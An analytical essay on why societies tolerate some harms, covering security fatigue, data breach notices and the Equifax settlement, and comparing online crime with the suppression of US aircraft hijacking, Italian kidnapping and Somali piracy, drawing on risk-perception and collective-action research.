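Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came across security fatigue by accident. They interviewed 40 computer users by telephone about security at home and at work and found a general weariness in the answers, according to Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users*. CyberScoop reported that more than half said they felt overwhelmed and tired of being on constant alert. The researchers concluded that security fatigue causes "a sense of resignation and a loss of control", as quoted in the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches*.

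The researchers weren't looking for fatigue, so they probably didn't suggest the idea to the people they interviewed. But interviews with 40 people from the Washington area and central Pennsylvania can't show how common it is. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* also reports that the interviews took place in early 2011, more than five years before the study appeared in October 2016.

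Some of the people interviewed ignored security because they thought they had nothing worth stealing. One said of hackers, "If they want to steal my blueberry muffin recipe, they can go ahead." That person sounds more unconcerned than exhausted, and may have underestimated what a thief could do with an email account.

NIST recommended asking users to make fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple, and designing for consistent decisions. This advice is compatible with the finding that warnings work better when their appearance changes, because a designer can vary a warning's color or animation while keeping the choice the same, as Vance and colleagues did.

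Fatigue might fade if security became easier, but resignation could persist. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Nora Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting together, whether or not companies intend that effect.

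Draper and Turow theorize that companies cause resignation, but they don't measure how much. Some evidence from breach notices fits their theory. In 2020 nearly every organization that suffered a breach explained clearly how it happened. By 2025, 70% of notices gave no information about the attack, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026). People who don't know what happened will find it harder to decide what to do. But companies also have a simpler reason to leave out details, since customers' lawyers could use them in court.

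### Herley's calculation

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thought that people who ignored security advice were often making a sensible decision. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the time that advice takes with the losses it could prevent. He estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year. Divided among 180 million adults online, that came to

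$60 million / 180 million = $0.33 each

At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for a little under three minutes (Herley gives 2.6). Even if advice on avoiding phishing worked perfectly, it would therefore be worth following only if it took the average person less than three minutes a year.

Experts were asking for much more. They wanted people to check web addresses for misspellings, then for the wrong ending, and then for a real bank's name in the wrong place. Herley calculated what it would cost if everyone spent one minute a day on this, now valuing their time at twice the minimum wage:

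180 million × 365/60 hours × $14.50 = $15.9 billion a year

That is about 265 times the phishing losses. He also thought $0.33 probably overstated what users could save, because banks refunded most of the stolen money. Customers presumably paid for some of those refunds through fees, but one customer's vigilance would barely change the fees.

The losses in this calculation are now badly out of date. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to online crime in 2025, or about $84 for each of roughly 250 million adults. At $14.50 an hour, preventing all of it would be worth almost six hours of each adult's time a year, or nearly a minute a day. Counting unreported losses would raise that figure, and valuing time more highly would lower it. Scam victims often bear the loss themselves. Even so, a minute a day is very little time to follow all the security advice, including on passwords, updates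 and suspicious calls.

Herley also relies on averages, though people differ widely in how much they gain from caution. An elderly person with substantial savings has much more to gain than a student with an empty bank account. He showed that ignoring advice can be reasonable, but not that this is why people ignore it. Someone who dismisses a warning without reading it hasn't weighed anything, even if a careful calculation would have led to the same choice.

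His argument is strongest against advice that demands constant effort for a small benefit. For example, he found no evidence that a browser's warning about a website's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm. If almost every alarm is false, people who learn to ignore them lose little until a real one comes.

### What people do with a breach notice

All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost. Lawmakers hoped that people would protect themselves and that bad publicity would make companies more careful. For *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,038 American adults in 2015 and found that 26% remembered receiving a notice in the previous year. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's recent survey of 1,040 people, 80% had received one in the past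 year, and nearly 40% had received three to five.

The newer figures seem too high for the whole population. If 40% of adults received at least three notices and another 40% at least one, the average is at least 1.6 per adult, or 400 million notices for 250 million adults. The center's own *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) gives a count of 297.5 million for 2025. Some people may have counted alerts from a bank or password manager, or notices from late 2024, a year with several enormous breaches. The center estimated another 471.2 million notices in the first half of 2026, including 275 million from a single breach at the education platform Canvas, some of whose victims may live outside the United States.

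Most people take some action after a breach notice. In the survey by Ablon and colleagues, 51% of those who had ever received a notice changed a password or PIN after the most recent one, and 22% did nothing. In a 2021 Identity Theft Resource Center survey of 1,050 people, 48% changed the password on the affected account and 16% did nothing, according to TechNewsWorld.

The surveys disagree much more about free credit monitoring, which alerts people to new activity in their credit records. RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016) reported that 62% of people offered it accepted, and argued that this counted against "breach fatigue". Only about 60% of those notified had received an offer, so about 37% of everyone notified accepted. That is still more than three times the 11% in the 2021 survey, as reported in Bitdefender's *Half of consumers don’t follow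 up on data breach notification practices*. An official at Experian, which sells such services, had put the usual figure below 10% of those affected. People may remember accepting more offers than they did, so the 62% is weak evidence against fatigue.

Only 3% of people in the 2021 survey froze their credit, which stops a thief from opening most new accounts in the victim's name. Herley's reasoning doesn't explain this well. Suppose a freeze takes half an hour to set up and lasts ten years. At $14.50 an hour, that time is worth $7.25, or about 73 cents a year. The freeze is worthwhile if it prevents even a one-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $1,000. Lifting it before applying for a loan takes extra time, but many people would still benefit.

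Resignation explains some of the inaction. In 2021, 26% of those who took no action said their data was already out there. Others expected the company to fix the problem (29%), didn't know what to do (17%) or thought the notice was a scam (14%). In the newer survey, 46% of those who took no action felt that nothing they could do would help, according to Checkbook's *Don't Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026). The questions may have differed, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that resignation has grown.

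Notices can also arrive too late to be of much use. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people, and the final notification came twenty months later, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

### Equifax and the $5.21 payment

In 2017 hackers stole the personal information of about 147.9 million Americans from Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus. The company later agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million. People could claim free credit monitoring or, if they already had it, a cash payment of up to $125.

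The settlement set aside $31 million for those cash payments, enough to pay $125 to 248,000 people. Far more people applied, so each got less. When the money went out in December 2022, many recipients reported getting $5.21, and one got $2.64, according to NBC4 WCMH-TV's *Equifax breach payments start going out* (2022). The station inferred that about 5.95 million people had claimed, or 4% of those affected. If everyone affected had claimed, each would have received 21 cents.

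Equifax (2024) said a final round of payments would raise the total cash paid to these claimants, and to people who claimed for losses or time, to about $70 million, or about 47 cents for each person whose data the hackers took.

Equifax paid more than the small payments suggest, because the settlement also covered credit monitoring and help with identity theft. People with documented losses could claim up to $20,000. US investigators blamed hackers from the Chinese military, and Equifax says there is no evidence that anyone sold or used the data. If that is right, most people's financial losses may have been small.

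Someone who expected $125 from the Equifax settlement and received $5.21 had little reason to bother with the next one. Consumers also couldn't punish Equifax by leaving, because credit bureaus collect data on people who never chose to do business with them.

### Whether quiet users have consented

The best evidence that people accept breaches is how they treat the companies responsible. Ablon and colleagues found that 77% of respondents were satisfied with how the company handled their most recent breach, and only 11% stopped doing business with it. A company could reasonably conclude that most of its customers were not very bothered by the breach.

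That conclusion goes too far, because people were rating the company's response rather than the breach itself. They said measures to prevent another breach would satisfy them most, ahead of compensation or an apology. Staying with the company is also weak evidence of consent when leaving means changing health insurers or employers. A new company would need the same personal information, and customers can't easily tell whether it would protect that information better.

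People also say they are worried. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's recent survey, 60% of people said breaches made them anxious and 59% said breaches frustrated them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) found that 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data and 73% felt they had little or no control over what companies collected, according to MediaPost.

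Support for stricter rules is a better test of consent. In the same study, Pew Research Center found that 72% of adults wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, including 78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Since 73% feel little control over the data companies collect, at least 45% of adults must both feel little control and want more regulation (73 + 72 − 100), which is at least roughly 62% of those who feel little control. For most of them, inaction can't mean that they are happy with the present rules.

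These answers are a limited guide to policy. Pew asked about companies' use of data in general, which includes advertising as well as theft, and respondents could favor more regulation without giving anything up. Support might fall if regulation meant higher prices or less convenient services. Pew also found that 72% understood little or nothing about existing privacy laws, so many people may not know which new rules they want. And 71% had little or no trust that the government would hold technology leaders accountable for their mistakes, which may be why so few people who want stricter rules campaign for them.

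## Aircraft hijacking, kidnapping and piracy: crimes first tolerated, then suppressed

People can be resigned to a crime that is about to become rare. Around 1970, American airlines treated hijacking as a cost of doing business, much as many companies now treat ransomware, and Italy lived with frequent kidnappings for about two decades. Both crimes then fell to a few cases a year. Piracy off Somalia fell to a similar level, although it has started to come back.

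### How airlines learned to live with hijacking

Hijackers seized or tried to seize eight American airliners from 1961 through 1967 and 124 from 1968 through 1972, according to Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978). Most of the early hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba. In January 1969 alone, they diverted eight airliners there, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments and Milestones Perfecting the People Filter*.

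Airlines told their crews to do whatever an armed hijacker asked. The journalist Brendan Koerner told KCRW that airlines thought they could tolerate 25 to 35 hijackings a year because they always got the plane back, usually recovered any ransom, and seldom had a passenger hurt. Searching everyone would have cost much more. The airlines chose to accept the risk, though it fell largely on their passengers.

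*The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes the compromise that followed. In 1969 John Dailey, the chief psychologist of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote a short checklist of suspicious behavior for ticket agents. In a trial at nine airports, the agents picked out 1,268 of 226,000 passengers for a discreet check with a metal detector, and police arrested 24 of them on weapons or drug charges. The airlines voluntarily adopted the system that November because hardly anyone noticed it, and there was only one hijacking in January 1970 and one in February.

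The checklist worked only when ticket agents paid attention. In June 1970, two overwhelmed agents in Phoenix let through Arthur Barkley, who hijacked a TWA flight over a tax dispute and demanded $100 million. TWA had no plan for a ransom demand, so it collected $100,750 from two banks and delivered it. Barkley was furious at the amount. The FBI eventually captured him, but the publicity set off a new wave of hijackings.

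That September, after Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners, President Nixon announced a force of 4,000 armed sky marshals and a small ticket tax to pay for it. The airlines' trade association objected that most passengers would be paying for guards who weren't on their flight. Congress never passed the tax, and at times only about 800 marshals were on duty. If each had flown alone on two flights a day, they would have covered about one in nine of the roughly 14,000 daily departures by U.S. airlines.

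Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, began selling American travelers hijacking insurance. According to Koerner, a $75 premium per flight bought $500 for each day of captivity and $5,000 if the traveler died. The price was far too high, since with about 25 hijackings a year among five million flights, a $10,000 payout would have justified a premium of about five cents.

In June 1971 a hijacker walked onto the tarmac without a boarding pass, then shot and killed a TWA passenger, Howard Franks. TWA refused to change its procedures, and its spokesman asked, "How far can the airlines go?"

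### Flight 49 and universal screening

In November 1972, three men hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 and demanded $10 million. They turned down an offer of $500,000 and threatened to bomb Oak Ridge, a nuclear research site in Tennessee, according to Slate's *Louis Moore Hijacked a Plane to Teach the City of Detroit a Lesson*. The airline delivered part of the money, and the hijackers flew on to Cuba, where authorities arrested them, according to CFR Education. The threat endangered people on the ground as well as passengers, which made it much harder to leave the problem to the airlines. On January 5, 1973, airports began screening every passenger and carry-on bag.

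American airlines had one hijacking in 1973 and ten more by the fall of 1976. By the summer of 1973, Time's *American Notes Eureka Something Works* called the campaign against hijacking a rare success for Washington. Legal changes accompanied screening. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, and American courts had begun handing down sentences that averaged almost 30 years.

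Using data through 1972, Landes estimated how the number of hijackings responded to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. He then forecast how many hijackings would have occurred from 1973 to 1976 without screening, if the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. The forecast was 52 to 71, compared with the 11 that occurred. By this estimate, the new measures prevented between 41 and 60 hijackings.

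He attributed about 55% of this reduction to screening before boarding and the rest to the higher chance of arrest once a hijacking began. The agreement with Cuba can account for only part of that remainder, because just 25% of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba in 1972. That share had fallen from 96% in 1969 as news spread of how badly Cuba treated hijackers. Screening also made arrests easier, because a crew could assume that a hijacker who claimed to have a bomb was probably bluffing.

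The 55% is less certain than it looks. Landes assumed an 81% chance of arrest in 1972 for his forecast, but elsewhere he reports that police caught only 60% of that year's hijackers within a year. Using 60% in the forecast would have given more of the credit to arrests.

Landes tested the theory that hijacking had simply been a fad, using foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad's strength. His model predicted that American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 would have been 15–19% lower if foreign ones had been half as common, and 55–63% lower if police had caught 80% of hijackers instead of 45%. This is fairly good evidence against the fad theory. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, Lafree and Piquero, 2005) also found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints discouraged hijackers other than terrorists.

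Screening added about $194 million to security costs from 1973 to 1976, or 26 cents per passenger. Airlines and airports paid most of this and could recover it through fares. The cost per hijacking prevented was $3.24 million to $9.25 million, depending on how much of the drop in hijackings one credits to screening. Landes called these costs "enormous". He calculated that screening was worth the money only if being hijacked was as bad for the average passenger as losing between $76,718 and $219,221.

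He also left out passengers' time. At 26 cents per passenger, the $194 million in extra security spending covers about 734 million passengers. If each lost five minutes and their time was worth $4 an hour, the lost time would come to about $245 million, more than the security spending.

On these figures, the airlines' original calculation doesn't look foolish. Its main defect, which Landes's figures share, is that it considered only ordinary hijackings. Flight 49 had raised the possibility of a hijacking that killed thousands of people, and even a small chance of that could justify the expense. Americans had tolerated the hijacking wave for about five years.

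### Italy's kidnappings and the asset freeze

Italy took much longer to act. Barbieri and Mete's *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (2021) counts 688 kidnappings for ransom from 1968 through 2012. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south, probably carried out most of them, often seizing businessmen in the north and hiding them in the Calabrian mountains.

| Period | Kidnappings | Average per year |
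|---|---|---|
| 1974–1984 | 511 | 46 |
| 1985–1994 | 102 | 10 |
| All other years from 1968 to 2012 | 75 | 3 |

In the 654 cases with more detail, the kidnappers released 440 hostages, police or others freed 94, and 41 escaped. The other 79 died.

Ransom kidnapping had far more victims than political kidnapping but received only a fraction of the public attention (Montalbano, 2016, *Ransom kidnapping*). The wave of kidnappings was over by the time the first official document devoted to the subject, a parliamentary report, was approved in October 1998 (Mazzenzana, 2017, *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*).

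One of the last cases helped to change this. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire (about €8 million in 2021 money). His family paid one billion, which the gang called a first installment. In 1989 his mother went to Calabria and chained herself in a town square, and television coverage made her famous as "Mother Courage". Casella freed himself in January 1990, after 743 days. Around that time, security forces killed four members of another gang before a planned kidnapping.

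In March 1991 Italy's parliament passed a law that froze the assets of kidnapped people and their close relatives and punished unauthorized go-betweens. If families couldn't pay, kidnappers would have no reason to take hostages. But the first families to face the law had to risk a relative's life to protect future victims, and many looked for ways around it.

By July 1992, when kidnappers in Sardinia released a young boy, Farouk Kassam, the left-wing newspaper *L'Unità* was attacking the policy. Its article *È la prova, la linea dura non serve* ("It's the proof, the hard line doesn't work", 1992) argued that the case would have ended differently if the authorities had frozen his family's assets. One case couldn't prove much about deterrence, since the law was meant to prevent kidnappings rather than resolve them.

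Nieddu, Salvi and colleagues (1998), a group of senators who wanted to soften the freeze, gave the best defense of it in *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione*. They pointed out that kidnappings and ransoms had both fallen since the law, though they admitted that the law wasn't the only reason. They thought the freeze made captivity longer, because families had to find secret ways to pay, often through professional go-betweens with links to the kidnappers. But longer captivity was riskier for the gang, whose members tended to fall out after about six months. The senators proposed keeping the freeze and letting judges authorize a ransom when the hostage's life was in danger.

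Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation for the end of kidnapping, and the dates support them. Even if all 102 kidnappings from 1985 to 1994 had happened before 1991, those six years would have averaged 17 a year, already 63% below the earlier level. They give more weight to electoral pressure after the Casella case, harsher prison conditions and better coordination between rival police forces. They also think the state probably kept paying some ransoms in secret after 1991.

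The same dates weaken their own explanation, because most of the fall also came before the Casella case. Two other developments fit the timing better. The 'Ndrangheta was moving into the cocaine trade during the 1980s, and kidnapping had become the specialty of a few families in one part of Calabria, whom the police knew increasingly well. The law and the political pressure probably helped end a crime that was already declining.

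Underreporting is unlikely to explain much of the fall in kidnappings. The Strategist's *To pay or not to pay* claims, in arguing against a ban on ransomware payments, that families stopped reporting kidnappings after 1991, and some surely did. But a wealthy person's disappearance is hard to hide for months, and Barbieri and Mete found that families reported almost all kidnappings.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) found in *Evidence of marginal deterrence* that more hostages died after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and that the death rate fell when it later raised the penalty for murdering them. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the main witness. Some of Italy's attempts at suppression therefore harmed hostages and their families, as did the 17 years of tolerance between the surge of 1974 and the 1991 law.

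### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

Kidnapping remains endemic in many other countries, and companies that work there insure their employees against it. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, the number of cases and the cost of resolving them are predictable enough for insurers to sell this cover. The article summarizes research by the political economist Anja Shortland, mainly on why insurance doesn't drive ransoms out of control.

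Shortland (2015) argues in *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* that quick, generous payments raise later ransoms and attract new kidnappers. Suppose an insurer could free a hostage a month sooner by paying an extra $100,000, which would save it $150,000 in other costs. The higher payment would add $20,000 to each of the next 20 ransoms, or $400,000 in total. An insurer with a tenth of the market would bear $40,000 of that and come out $10,000 ahead by paying. An insurer with the whole market would lose $350,000, so it would refuse.

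Economic theory predicts that a single company will take over the kidnap insurance market, or that a government will have to regulate it. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) found instead that several insurers competed to sell this insurance, all of them at Lloyd's. Lloyd's works like a club whose members cooperate to control ransoms, because a kidnapping boom would ruin the business for all of them.

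Insurers control ransoms mostly through slow bargaining. They send a specialist to advise the family or employer, who typically starts low and raises the offer in shrinking steps. Offers of $50,000, $75,000, $87,500 and $93,750, for example, suggest to the kidnappers that the money will run out at about $100,000. The customer usually has to keep the policy secret and pay the ransom before claiming it back, so that the kidnappers see a family struggling to raise cash rather than an insurance company.

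This system breaks down when someone outside it pays too much. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that representatives of uninsured victims, sometimes national governments, can raise prices for everyone else. *The New York Times* estimated in 2014 that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, almost all of it from European governments.

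Cyber insurers lacked such discipline when ransomware demands were small and paid without much question, Shortland said in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*. But even successful kidnap insurance is a form of absorption. It saves lives and keeps ransoms affordable, so companies can go on working in dangerous places while kidnappers continue to operate.

### Somali piracy

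Shipowners relied on much the same insurers and negotiators when Somali pirates began seizing large ships. The pirates would approach in small boats, climb aboard, sail the ship to the Somali coast and hold it and its crew, often for months, until a plane dropped the ransom by parachute. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports of piracy, attributed 111 attacks to Somali pirates in 2008 and 237 in 2011. The World Bank's *Pirate Trails* (2013) estimated that the pirates took between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms from 2005 through 2012.

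The insurers couldn't hold these ransoms down. The One Earth Future Foundation, an American research group, estimated that the average ransom rose from about $150,000 in 2005 to $5.4 million in 2010. An idle cargo ship, if large, can cost its owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so the owner has a strong reason to pay quickly, which Shortland warns against.

The foundation estimated that Somali piracy cost between $6.6 billion and $6.9 billion in 2011, of which only about $160 million was ransom. The largest item was fuel, because ships burned much more of it when they sped up to outrun pirates. Shipping companies paid about 80% of the total, and governments paid most of the rest by sending warships.

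The European Union began naval patrols in December 2008, and NATO and American-led forces also took part. Attacks still rose for three years, because the pirates used captured vessels as floating bases and moved far out into the Indian Ocean, which was too large to patrol. Meanwhile, many governments and shipowners resisted putting armed guards on merchant ships, fearing that gunfights would get sailors killed.

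That resistance weakened as attacks continued, and in late 2011 Britain announced that it would let British ships there carry armed guards. Attacks fell to 75 in 2012, 15 in 2013 and none in 2015. During those years, pirates captured no ship with armed guards aboard. The guards probably deserve more credit than the patrols, which had been there since 2008, but the navies were also becoming more aggressive. In May 2012 European forces attacked a pirate base on shore for the first time. By then shipowners had been paying large ransoms for about four years.

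The onshore causes of piracy remained, and protection at sea eventually weakened, whereas airports have never stopped screening passengers. Shipping associations stopped classifying the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area in January 2023, and late that year attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on ships in the Red Sea drew warships away. In December 2023 pirates seized the *Ruen*, the first large merchant ship they had captured since 2017. Indian commandos retook it three months later, but in April 2024 the owners of another captured ship, the *Abdullah*, reportedly paid a $5 million ransom. The steady-state model predicts this kind of resurgence when the removal rate falls while offenders can still enter the trade.

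### Why these crimes were easier to stop than online ones

Every hijacker had to walk through an airport, and the government had only a few hundred airports to secure. A hijacker who couldn't get a gun past the gate had no other way onto the plane. Spammers needed hosts and banks, but they could replace a host within days or weeks and a bank within months.

Hijackers also had to be present at the crime, so they risked prison or death if they failed. A ransomware gang that fails to break into a company loses some time and can try another the same day. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Landes counted 17 later attempts to copy him. Police caught 14 of the hijackers and killed the other three, and the 11 who went to prison received an average of 43 years. Engineers also modified the planes so that the rear door wouldn't open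 in flight.

Holding a hostage is also slow and dangerous. Kidnappers have to feed and guard the victim, and pirates had to anchor a ship where satellites could see it. A gang that steals data has no one to guard and can hold files from a hundred companies at once.

Somali pirates had a safe haven on land, where the government could do little to arrest them, but guards could still stop them from boarding ships. The online equivalent would be to defend every network that a gang might attack, including those of millions of organizations, many with no security staff.

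## What separates tolerated harms from those societies refuse to live with

Hijackers, kidnappers and pirates were easier to stop because they had to show up in person. But their crimes also differ from online ones in whom they hurt, how badly, and who would have to pay to stop them, so physical presence may not be why they became rare. The first four harms in the table persist at a high level. The last three became rare, although Somali piracy has partly returned. The last column gives judgments about what could happen.

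| Harm | Size and spread of losses | Who bears them | Can police reach offenders? | Chokepoint | Who would pay for suppression | Worst plausible event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Seconds or cents each, for billions of people | Users and email providers | Sometimes, but many hide | Banks, for spam that sells goods | Banks and card networks | Malicious software that spreads worldwide by email |
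| Robocalls | Annoyance for most, thousands of dollars for scam victims | People who answer | Seldom | Careless carriers, which are easy to replace | Phone carriers | A scam that empties many people's savings |
| Card fraud | About 18 cents per $100 on US debit cards | Merchants, banks, some cardholders | Seldom | Card networks, which can't spot every thief | Merchants and banks | Theft of hundreds of millions of card numbers |
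| Ransomware | Rare for any one organization, but up to billions of dollars | Victims, their suppliers, customers and patients | Affiliates sometimes, leaders in Russia hardly ever | None that is hard to replace | Governments, and victims who refuse to pay | Many hospitals or a fuel network down for weeks |
| Hijacking | A planeload of people, about 25 times a year in the US | Passengers and airlines | Usually, outside havens | Airport gates | Airlines and airports, then passengers | A deliberate crash into a city or nuclear site |
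| Italian kidnapping | A hostage for months and much of a family's wealth | Wealthy families | Yes, with difficulty | Families' assets, in part | Taxpayers and hostages' families | Death of the hostage |
| Somali piracy | A crew for months and millions of dollars in ransom | Crews and shipowners | At sea, but not on land | None, but guards can protect each ship | Shipowners and navies | Loss of a loaded tanker and its crew |

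### Chosen risks and dreaded risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people find acceptable from how much they already live with. He argued that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths. His data suggested that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

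Starr's numbers don't hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit went with about 64 times the risk. The involuntary curve rested on just three usable points, one of which was motor vehicles, a risk that many drivers would call voluntary. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk was not a constant 1,000 to 1.

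Starr's general idea doesn't distinguish the tolerated harms in the table from the others either. Nobody chooses to be a victim of any of these crimes, although people do choose to use email and to fly. His measure of risk, the death rate, would also rate hijacking as a minor problem, because hijackers seldom hurt anyone. His emphasis on benefits explains why societies keep email despite spam, but societies also kept air travel and still stopped most hijackings.

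He also assumed that people accept the risks they live with. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough* (1978) by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered the current risks too high. The sample was small and far from typical, but their answers illustrate why the present level of a harm is poor evidence that people accept it.

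Slovic's "Perception of Risk" (1987) explains the table better. He found that people judge hazards largely by dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or fatal. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. People most want the government to reduce the hazards they dread. All three suppressed crimes involved hostages who might die, while spam and card fraud inspire very little dread.

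Dread explains the timing less well. Americans put up with frequent hijackings for about five years, and most of the decline in Italian kidnapping came before the public outcry over Cesare Casella. Unfamiliarity explains it even less well, because hijacking was already familiar when the government suppressed it, and ransomware payments became routine while the crime was still fairly new.

Slovic also observed that an accident can cause alarm out of proportion to its damage if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The threat to crash Flight 49 into a nuclear site was that kind of event. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) broadened this idea into a theory of how psychological and social processes can produce strong concern about risks that experts consider minor. The theory is plausible, but it is easier to apply after the public has reacted than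 before.

People tolerate road deaths, even though crashes killed about 41,000 Americans in 2023. Driving ranks fairly low on Slovic's dread scale because most fatal crashes kill one or two people and drivers feel in control. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society puts too little effort into reducing familiar, voluntary risks like driving and too much into reducing rare but striking ones like terrorism.

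Societies that tolerate road deaths have still worked to reduce them. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966, with the help of seat belts, safer cars and drunk-driving laws. Driving is also useful, and a ban would take away people's way of getting to work. Nobody would lose anything comparable if ransomware disappeared, so road deaths are a weak precedent for accepting crime.

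### Who has a reason to act

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue their common interests because each member benefits whether or not he contributes. This offers a possible explanation for why societies tolerate some harms that doesn't depend on what people fear. Suppose a $1 million campaign against spam would save 250 million people $1 each. The country would come out $249 million ahead, but anyone who paid for the campaign alone would get back only $1. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake is more likely to act.

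This fits spam and robocalls well. It also fits the most successful campaign against spam merchants, in which one large software company had enough at stake to pursue everyone selling counterfeits of its products but little reason to pursue anyone else.

Ransomware fits his argument even though a single attack can cost its victim millions of dollars, because organizations don't know in advance which of them a gang will attack. Before an attack, the expected loss is spread thinly across all of them, and afterward the victim mainly wants its files back. The companies with a steady interest in ransomware are insurers, negotiators and security firms, which also earn money from it. They don't necessarily want more attacks, but this income gives them less reason to campaign for an end to them.

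Hijacking fits only the first half of Olson's argument. The airlines, a small, organized group that would have had to pay for screening, resisted it for years. Passengers got screening anyway, even though they were a large, unorganized group. Olson's argument can explain the delay but not why it ended, which was probably because hijackings also threatened people on the ground.

Shipowners fighting piracy avoided much of the problem because they didn't have to act together. An owner who hired guards protected his own ship immediately. Companies can also protect themselves against spam and ransomware, with filters and backups. But private protection suppresses a crime only if it also makes the offender's business much worse. A pirate could be shot in a failed boarding, whereas a spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked.

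### How surviving a danger makes it normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organization can come to accept a danger without intending to. Hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA's engineers became more confident that such damage was tolerable, and they judged later flights by the new standard. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In January 1986, after 24 successful shuttle missions, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

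Her later chapter *System Effects* explains why the warnings had so little effect. Engineers sometimes saw less damage on the next flight, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur, and other damage happened so often that it looked like normal operation. NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying with ambiguous ones because it had a schedule to meet, and its safety offices depended on NASA for money and on project engineers for information.

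The airlines went through something similar. Each plane that came back from Cuba made the next hijacking seem manageable, until Flight 49 went beyond anything they had planned for. Ransoms also grew in steps, from small sums to millions of dollars. But Vaughan's theory fits ransomware less closely, because NASA's engineers believed the damage did not threaten safety, while a company that pays a ransom knows something has gone wrong.

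Normalization occurred before hijacking was suppressed and also occurs in crimes that persist, so it can't explain the difference between them. It is more useful for understanding relapses. NASA made many reforms after Challenger but failed to make its safety offices independent, and later political and budget decisions undid some of those reforms. In 2003, after years of falling foam had come to seem routine, a piece of foam insulation fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Somali piracy also returned after shipping associations stopped treating the area as high-risk, although the warships' move to the Red Sea probably mattered more. Both examples suggest that safety can weaken support for the measures that produced it.

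### Ransomware deaths in hospitals

Attacks on hospitals have not ended tolerance of ransomware, which suggests that danger to life is not enough to make a society refuse to live with a harm. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used Medicare claims to study 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals from 2016 through 2021. They compared patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began with those discharged in the previous five weeks. Because patients still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, they then checked whether the difference was larger than at hospitals that hadn't been attacked.

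After ransomware attacks, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%, compared with other hospitals in the same state. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Compared with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36.0%. The published version gives a range of 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

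The increase in deaths was larger in the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the deaths. The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened deaths that were already close, or the study may have been too small to detect a longer-term effect. The evidence that ransomware kills hospital patients is good, but the number of years of life lost is much less certain.

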